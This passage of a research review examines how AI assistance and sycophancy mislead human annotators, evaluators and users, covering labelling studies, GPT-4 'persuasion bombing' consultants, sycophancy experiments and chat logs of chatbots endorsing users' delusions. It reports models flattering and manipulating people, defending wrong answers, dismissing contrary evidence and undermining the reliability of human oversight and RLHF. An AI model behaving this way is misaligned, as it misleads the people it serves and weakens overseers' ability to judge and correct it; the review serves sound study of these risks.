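Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time went on answering a question about the suggestions' quality. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their results on simple checks of understanding did not change significantly.

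Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision (P, the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (R, the share of the right labels that the model finds). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people had chosen alone and 0.79 against those they had chosen with its help. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when graded against labels chosen with the help of its own suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the reference labels changed. An evaluator who built a benchmark this way could report excellent results for a mediocre model.

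It is harder to say whether the assisted labels were worse. The labels required interpretation, and people who worked alone often disagreed about them, so GPT-4's suggestions may have captured things they had missed. But the suggestions could have changed the conclusions of a study based on these labels. Annotators identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 quotes when they worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Annotators for AI companies also make many judgments that require interpretation, such as whether a reply is manipulative or a refusal is excessive.

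More agreement among annotators would not show that the labels had improved, because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions. A second model might not be a very independent check either, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with people who had worked alone. Schroeder and colleagues think experts might follow suggestions less readily than their crowdworkers did, but they did not test any experts.

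### The effort of correcting a machine

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with definite answers. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output but had prepared them themselves, which let them control where the errors were. Each person checked ten figures, one at a time. Only the last seven counted towards their score, and four of those were wrong.

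Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group missed more errors than the other half, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy did not fall, although the abstract emphasises the missed errors. Accuracy was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors.

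For an overseer, though, the balance between the two kinds of mistake may matter more than the total. An evaluator who has to write a long report to fail a model but can pass it with one click faces the same incentive as these participants, and the report takes far more effort than typing a number. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people decide whether an output is wrong and another group correct it.

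Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 1,230 of them had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people do, and may therefore miss more errors when they check AI systems.

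Early mistakes by the supposed AI made no clear difference. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half, but both groups handled the remaining seven in much the same way. By contrast, people in the quiz with Claude grew warier after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. In this experiment, any difference in first impressions may have faded quickly because everyone then saw the same seven figures, more than half of them wrong. Participants may also have judged each figure afresh. A laboratory can't assume that a few planted errors at the start of a shift will keep annotators alert for the rest of it.

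Bonuses did not help either. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task if they finished in the top tenth, but they were no more accurate than the others. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible £6 bonus also had no significant effect. These bonuses were small and hard to win, which may be why they made little difference. Another possible explanation is that participants did not understand the rules about which figures were valid, so more money could not help them apply those rules. They caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of the errors that broke the rules.

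A participant who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57 percent, only about ten points below the actual results. Beck and colleagues compared different ways of reviewing an AI's work but had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the supposed AI made people less accurate.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Katherine Kellogg of MIT, Steven Randazzo of Harvard and colleagues recorded how GPT-4 responded when management consultants questioned its answers. The consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, were using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, when consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its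 efforts, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. The researchers called this escalation "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the study differ on how many consultants took part. Walsh describes 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* adds that there were 132 attempts to validate the model's answers. Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, 132 times in all. The number of prompts fits this explanation, since 4,339 prompts would be about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72. If so, most of the consultants never challenged the model, which may be as worrying as the effect on those who did.

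The study is weak evidence about how a current model would behave, because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. It also had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the extra argument came from the consultants' challenges, or whether a human analyst would have defended a recommendation in the same way. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubted that the task had a correct answer, and noted that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor. Graders did score one recommendation as correct, but a business case leaves more room for honest disagreement than a failed software test. Counting the model's tactics also doesn't measure how many consultants they persuaded.

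If a model defends right and wrong answers equally firmly, questioning it reveals as little as questioning a sycophantic one. A consultant who recalculates the sales figures in a spreadsheet, or an evaluator who reruns a failed test, gets evidence that doesn't depend on how the model responds to criticism.

### From a misled annotator to the next model

RLHF can train the next model to give the convincing but wrong answers that annotators prefer. If annotators then approved an even larger share of that model's mistakes, and developers trained on those ratings, repeating the cycle would make each model harder to judge than the last.

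This depends on annotators making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose they pick the better of two answers 90 percent of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 2.2 under the usual formula. If random slips then reverse a fifth of their picks, they choose the better answer 74 percent of the time and its advantage falls to about 1.0. The reward model still learns to prefer the better answer, but less strongly. If annotators instead prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain right one 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, and collecting more of their ratings reinforces that error.

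AI suggestions may make annotators' errors less random and more systematic. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who labelled text from scratch made fairly random errors, while people who reviewed automatic labels made more systematic ones. Annotators also have consistent preferences of their own. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of Anthropic's training data, annotators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

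Wen and colleagues tested one full cycle of this loop on the reading questions. They trained a model on real people's ratings and found that new people approved more of its mistakes. But they did not train another model on the verdicts of the people it had misled, so their experiment can't show whether the problem grows with each cycle. Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues measured how people labelled or checked the data, but did not train a model on the results. Researchers could test the next cycle by training one model on misled annotators' ratings and another on corrected ratings of the same outputs, then asking new annotators to check both.

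The loop might not keep growing, because developers combine human ratings with automatic tests and feedback from other models, and they can replace ratings that turn out to be poor. They also sometimes notice when training has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. But a wrong program that passes every quick check is harder to notice than flattery, and Wen and colleagues warn that it can mislead developers who check a few examples by hand just as it misleads annotators.

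Only one of these studies tested whether good checking could also produce better training data, and its attempt failed. Recchia and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-4o on 72 records of web research by their two best performers, hoping that it would learn to investigate questions as those people had. GPT-4o was no more accurate when given the research this model generated than when asked the question alone.

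## Experiments on models that agree with the user

RLHF can also teach a model to agree with people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites research that traces sycophancy at least partly to annotators' preference for agreeable answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes earlier work reporting that an answer that agrees with the user can win a comparison even if it is no more truthful than the alternative. An annotator who can't check an answer will probably judge it partly by what they already believe, so an answer that repeats their mistake will look more accurate than one that corrects it.

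*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how strong this preference is. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose model took their side rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Given how much the ratings varied, a random member of that group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 59 percent of the time. Under the usual RLHF formula, a 59 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of almost 0.4, about the same as in the earlier example where a slight preference for confident answers became a settled habit. Annotators compare answers side by side and usually judge other people's problems, so their preference could be stronger or weaker than this.

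### How often models agree

Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than humans did, on average. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

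Those tests date from 2025. In November 2026, Naveed and Fain published tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under four sets of instructions. In one test, they repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In another, they compared its feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems when the user did and did not add a remark such as "I really like" the piece. They also described 1,591 conflicts from each side in turn, to see whether the model would tell both people they were not at fault.

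| Instructions to the model | Correct after repeated challenges | Feedback more positive when the user liked the work | Told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 65.2% | 19.4% |
| None | 59.6% | 94.7% | 24.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% | 91.6% | 40.7% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | 90.4% | 62.7% |

The feedback column leaves out ties, so 50 percent would mean that the user's remark made no difference. With no instructions, the model was about as responsive to what a user liked as when told to agree, but it was much better at keeping its factual answers. A laboratory that tested only one of these behaviours could therefore misjudge the others. The instructions hardly affected the model's factual knowledge. On general knowledge questions without pressure from a user, it scored between 53 and 54 percent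 under all four.

UNESCO and University College London found a similar pattern in a larger survey, which tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages on climate science (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90 percent of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). But repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models (EconoTimes, 2026, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*).

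It is harder to tell how the best models of late 2026 behave. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the UNESCO report does not give separate results for each of the 15 models. Illingworth put three false climate claims to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three products gave in. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that a few rounds of pressure could get chatbots to accept that the Earth is flat, but the university says AI companies have made substantial changes since then. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared the first replies of 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

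### Effects on conviction and choices

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants had the eight-round conversation about a conflict of their own. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

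| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

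These figures compare the effects of two one-sided models. Cheng and colleagues told one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. They did not include a neutral model or an unaided group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from sycophancy making them surer.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. A control group chatted with a model about cats and dogs. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy more highly relative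 to the average person's.

The last of these experiments, described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. To separate two parts of sycophancy, the researchers had some chatbots supply facts for or against the user's view and others only validate or disagree with it. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and the validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the Bayesian models in which selected evidence misleads even a perfect reasoner. It also suggests that a laboratory could remove all the compliments from a model's replies and still leave most of their effect on overseers' beliefs.

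Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence against these worries. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either with or without first chatting with an AI. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet when people who had leaned in opposite directions chatted with it, the gap between their choices shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow.

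The likely explanation is that even a biased set of arguments included some that people had not thought of. In tasks with a right answer, the AI raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but its users still ended up no further apart than people with no AI. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues also found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

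This makes it less likely that ordinary use of a current model entrenches people's opinions in general. But overseers may gain less from the extra arguments. Participants in the 30 tasks had only just formed their leanings, and a model could easily tell them something new about investing. A researcher who has worked on a hypothesis for months has probably already heard most of the general arguments, so the selection of arguments could have a larger effect.

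### Whether people notice

In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so an evaluator's suspicion may offer little protection against a model that agrees with them. In the preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Neither model was objective, since both had instructions about which side to take.

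In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. General distrust of AI may therefore do little to protect an overseer's judgment on a particular question.

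Naveed and Fain found that people can also trust a model less when it is told to put accuracy first. They had 200 people discuss three policy proposals with GPT-5.4-mini under one of the four sets of instructions. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.26 for the version with no instructions. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although it was also told to remain respectful. Participants changed their opinions about equally often under all four sets, in roughly 37 percent of discussions. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its independence. The researchers also measured accuracy on separate questions, and participants never had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasant one.

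People recognise sycophancy when it is strong enough. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a questionnaire about sycophancy, though the questions may have prompted them to look for it. Participants trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious (a correlation of about −0.3), but their trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically it seemed to agree. Participants in the 30-task experiment also found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

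These results suggest that people are more readily put off by flattery than by agreement. The experiments mostly asked about trust, quality and bias, so they support the claim that an agreeable model seems less biased more directly than the claim that it seems more accurate. A red-teamer will probably become suspicious of a model that praises them lavishly, but may have no such warning if the model calmly agrees and cites two relevant log lines.

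### Corrections that do not last

People who know about sycophancy often try to correct it by telling the model to be honest. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation* (Luthra, November 2026), a small study with no human participants, tested this approach with simulated users who expressed delusional beliefs. The study used Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model, but ran most of its tests on Haiku alone.

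Luthra tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own conduct partway through. Each time, the model challenged the user's belief, but went back to affirming it within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the original subject. The model had the necessary knowledge, since it criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

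Luthra suggests, but has not tested, that the model's earlier replies outweigh the correction. A language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so ten messages endorsing a belief remain in its input after one message questions it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) also found that failures were related to how far a model had already accepted the user's premises.

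Some models do not drift this way. 404 Media reported on a study of five models in which the safer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as conversations with a seemingly delusional user went on. But in *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 real users and found that longer histories substantially increased harmful replies. Larger or newer models were not consistently better. These histories may have contained earlier replies that endorsed the user's beliefs, which would fit Luthra's explanation.

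### Checking a hypothesis and judging the model's own conduct

None of these experiments studied AI researchers or evaluators at work, so any application to them is an inference. Suppose a researcher thinks a new training method has made a model more honest, and asks a chatbot to check. If the chatbot behaves like the one in the 30-task experiment, it will give about eight arguments in favour for every five against. If the researcher adds "I really like this explanation", the feedback will probably be even warmer. A researcher who doubted the method would get roughly the opposite ratio of arguments, so the balance of arguments is not evidence for the hypothesis. Individual arguments may still be useful, particularly ones the researcher can test.

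The closest experiment to this is by Batista and Griffiths. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule, in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960 to study how people test their own hypotheses. Unbiased examples helped them far more than an ordinary chatbot's examples did. A researcher can run an experiment that the chatbot had no part in choosing, but may not think to after a conversation that seems to have settled the question.

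A colleague could raise the objections an agreeable model leaves out. However, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in which sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. If something similar happens at work, a researcher used to an agreeable model might find a critical colleague more tiring and consult them less.

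When an evaluator asks a model whether its own behaviour was safe, the model's tendency to agree with the user can make its answer less informative. Suppose the evaluator writes, "This looks fine to me. Was it safe?" and the model says yes in 95 percent of cases where its behaviour was safe and 80 percent of cases where it was not. An evaluator who started with even odds should be only 54 percent confident after a yes that the behaviour was safe. If a neutral question lowered those rates to 90 and 30 percent, the evaluator should be 75 percent confident after a yes. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for models judging their own conduct.

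A suspicious evaluator could instead get a false confession from the model and record a false alarm. Asking the model to be honest might produce better answers for a few turns, but Luthra's results are a reason not to rely on its later answers in the same conversation. In that study, the model was also more critical of simulated AI agents than of simulated humans. An evaluator might therefore get a franker assessment by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and presenting it as another agent's work, though the evidence comes from only six simulated agents.

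### When agreement is right and disagreement misleads

Supportive answers are often correct. If an experienced engineer's first guesses are right 80 percent of the time, a model that always agrees with them will also be right 80 percent of the time, and one that always disagrees will be wrong just as often. The engineer can't use either model to check a particular guess, because its answer would be the same whether the guess was right or wrong.

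Disagreement can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, participants described ambiguous conflicts, and no one had established who was at fault, so the critical model may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The researchers left out a neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is hard to say what an unbiased answer would have looked like.

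The accurate version of GPT-5.4-mini had a similar effect on confidence. People became less sure of their opinions in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary version. The evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was weaker after correction for multiple tests. Reasonable people disagree about the subjects discussed, which included a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, so it is unclear whether the loss of confidence was an improvement. On factual questions, this version still gave a wrong final answer 18 percent of the time. An evaluator who took a model sticking to its answer as proof that it was right would be misled in those cases, much as the consultants could have been when GPT-4 kept defending its recommendation.

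## What long-term use of chatbots shows

Most experiments on persuasion and sycophancy last a few minutes. The evidence on longer use comes from chat logs, hospital records, company statistics and trials that ran for several weeks. It rarely concerns people at work, and much of it is about people who became seriously ill. Few overseers will become that ill, but the chat logs show, message by message, how a false belief can grow during a long exchange.

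### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some answered a survey that the researchers ran between September 2025 and January 2026 to find people who felt harmed by a chatbot. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

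The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how often long-term use leads to them. It describes what the chatbots and users wrote in cases that had already gone badly wrong.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might do. They then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score the messages on each code. A message endorsed a delusion if it seemed to express real belief in something impossible or highly implausible, as opposed to fiction or metaphor. These are the average rates across participants, so that the person who exchanged 121,415 messages doesn't dominate them:

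| What the message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot implied or claimed that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot dismissed evidence against the user's view | 2.7% |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did, and every participant received at least five messages endorsing them. Part of the difference may come from length, since a long reply is more likely than a short question to contain a delusional sentence.

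All these rates are approximate. To check them, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing Gemini's answers, which avoided the influence that AI suggestions have on annotators. Gemini's labels matched their majority verdict 78 percent of the time. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the researchers only 25 times, so some of the rates are probably too high. Gemini's errors nearly balanced on the code for chatbots endorsing delusions, where it wrongly flagged three of 20 messages and missed two.

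Some of the delusions began in conversations that resembled research. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another user showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' accounts that contradicted their belief, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. An overseer is very unlikely to go as far as either of these people. But a researcher could also show a chatbot a colleague's objection and have it explained away, and nobody would find that strange if the researcher's claim were ordinary.

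After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same stage. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already inclined to talk for hours might be more likely to prompt them. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore said only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," the spirals.

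### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

A chatbot could endorse a user's delusion thousands of times without strengthening it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in the same 19 people's logs. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. In the model, each delusional message raises the log-odds of another, and this effect halves after a certain number of turns.

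| Influence | Strength at first (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues' statistical model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The test statistic was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger effect.

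The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. This effect averaged 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion (e^1.09 ≈ 3). This fits Luthra's suggestion that a model's earlier replies outweigh a later correction, so a user who briefly doubts a delusion may get little help from the chatbot.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. Only an experiment could prove that, and trying to induce delusions would be unethical. Something the logs don't record, such as a week of poor sleep, could have affected what people wrote. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how firmly. If chatbots responded more enthusiastically to more convinced users, their replies would help predict the next message even without influencing it.

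### The clinical evidence

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis. Psychosis can involve delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, as well as hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Many of the people in news stories about AI psychosis may never have had a psychiatric assessment, and the label doesn't identify what made them ill.

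Doctors have had different impressions of how common these cases are. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected many such patients after reading the news but did not see them in his clinic, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients with delusions related to AI, so they searched the hospital's records.

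For their October 2026 preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched patient records for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept those of 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis, which the study defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

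Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports 28 cases of AI psychosis among the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt since December 2022, or 0.013 percent. Of the 28 patients, 61 percent were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 percent of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are new and confusing.

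Of the 28 cases, 17 (61 percent) were first episodes of psychosis. This percentage is not the risk that chatbots will harm someone in a first episode. Estimating that risk would require knowing how many first-episode patients used chatbots without getting worse. Doctors may also ask more about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes.

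Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the period, about 16 would have come after that date. The model's sycophancy may explain the excess. But chatbot use was growing over the same years, and doctors were hearing more about AI psychosis, so the number of recorded cases would probably have risen even without GPT-4o.

A keyword search can find only the patients whose doctors wrote about AI, so it probably missed some. The study also covers a single hospital system and relies on a rating method that nobody has clinically validated. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues ran a similar search of psychiatric records in Denmark and, according to Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the harms included stronger false beliefs, worse eating disorders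 and encouragement of self-harm.

### Cause, amplifier or theme

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause these illnesses, worsen existing ones, or only supply the subject of a patient's delusions. The best evidence that they can be a cause comes from people with no earlier illness. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who developed delusions while using a chatbot and had never had psychosis or mania before. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) appears to describe the same patient. She had worked on large language models, so technical knowledge did not protect her. But she had also lost a brother and gone without sleep, and the chatbot's effect can't be separated from the effects of grief and exhaustion in a single case.

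Most of the Vanderbilt cases fit the view that chatbots amplify an illness. The raters sorted the 28 patients into categories they had defined in advance, and 刘 (2026), in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, gives the full breakdown:

| Role of the chatbot | Share of the 28 cases |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: made existing symptoms worse | 64% |
| Object: became the subject of the delusion | 21% |
| Catalyst: new symptoms appeared during use | 11% |
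| Co-author: built a harmful fantasy with the user over time | 0% |
| None of these | 1 patient |

The Vanderbilt raters found no chatbots that had co-authored a delusion, which is surprising because Moore and colleagues found that chatbots had often helped to create the delusions in their logs. But the raters were reading doctors' notes, and a doctor may write that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about the conspiracy" without recording who first suggested what. The raters could therefore have missed co-authorship.

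In a recent paper, psychiatrists in Britain and Germany call the process an "amplification spiral". Dupré (2026) reports in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* that they attribute the spiral to chatbots that copy users' way of speaking, tailor replies to them and avoid contradicting them. Together, these features could make a chatbot feel like an independent person who happens to agree.

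The remaining view is that the illness was already under way and AI is only the theme of the delusions. Caldwell and Ho (2025) note in *Machine madness*, a report on a patient whose psychosis also involved drug use, that delusions often reflect what a society is talking about. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use fit this view well.

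These accounts lead to different predictions. If chatbots often cause psychosis, the number of first episodes should rise as more people use them. If they only supply a theme, the number should stay the same while the content of the delusions changes. If they amplify psychosis, episodes might become more severe or start earlier. A case series can't test these predictions, because it includes only people who became ill. More than one account may be right, since a chatbot could make one patient worse and only supply the theme of another's delusions.

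### What the companies' figures measure

Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* says that, by OpenAI's count, a small percentage of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so even one in 10,000 would be more than 80,000 people a week. But any group that large will include many people who are already ill, and a count of warning signs doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to them.

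*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues, covers a broader range of harm. The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The true rate is probably higher, since people who later realise they were misled have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

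The study also found that users were more likely to be misled if they treated the AI as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were in distress. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average, which fits the preference for agreeable answers seen in experiments.

Fewer than 1 percent of conversations about software had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms in the study, compared with about 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle. However, the researchers first screened out conversations that seemed to carry little risk, such as purely technical use of tools, so they might have missed an engineer who accepted a false explanation of a failed test. The study gives overseers good reason to think that delusions are rare in technical conversations,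 but much less evidence on ordinary mistaken beliefs about code.

### A base-rate example

Psychosis occurs in any large population, so a workforce may have cases by chance. The Vanderbilt study found 28 cases among 215,712 patients over about 40 months. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees would have 5,000 × 28 ÷ 215,712 ≈ 0.65 cases over a similar period. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48 percent. Anthropic's rates are unsuitable for this calculation because they are per conversation, and one person may have thousands of conversations.

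This estimate is not a forecast for any real company. It may be too high because the Vanderbilt rate applies to people who were receiving mental health care, and they are probably more likely than the average employee to develop psychosis. It may be too low because staff at an AI company use chatbots far more than most patients do, and because the hospital's search probably missed some cases. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

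The calculation also does not estimate how many illnesses chatbots would cause, because most of the 28 patients already had symptoms and some would have been just as ill without a chatbot. Counting only the three patients whose symptoms first appeared during use would reduce the expected number from 0.65 to 0.07, and even those three might have become ill anyway.

The example is more useful for checking anecdotes. One case in three years at a company of this size would roughly match the Vanderbilt rate, so on its own it would be weak evidence that working with AI is especially dangerous.

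### Slow changes of opinion

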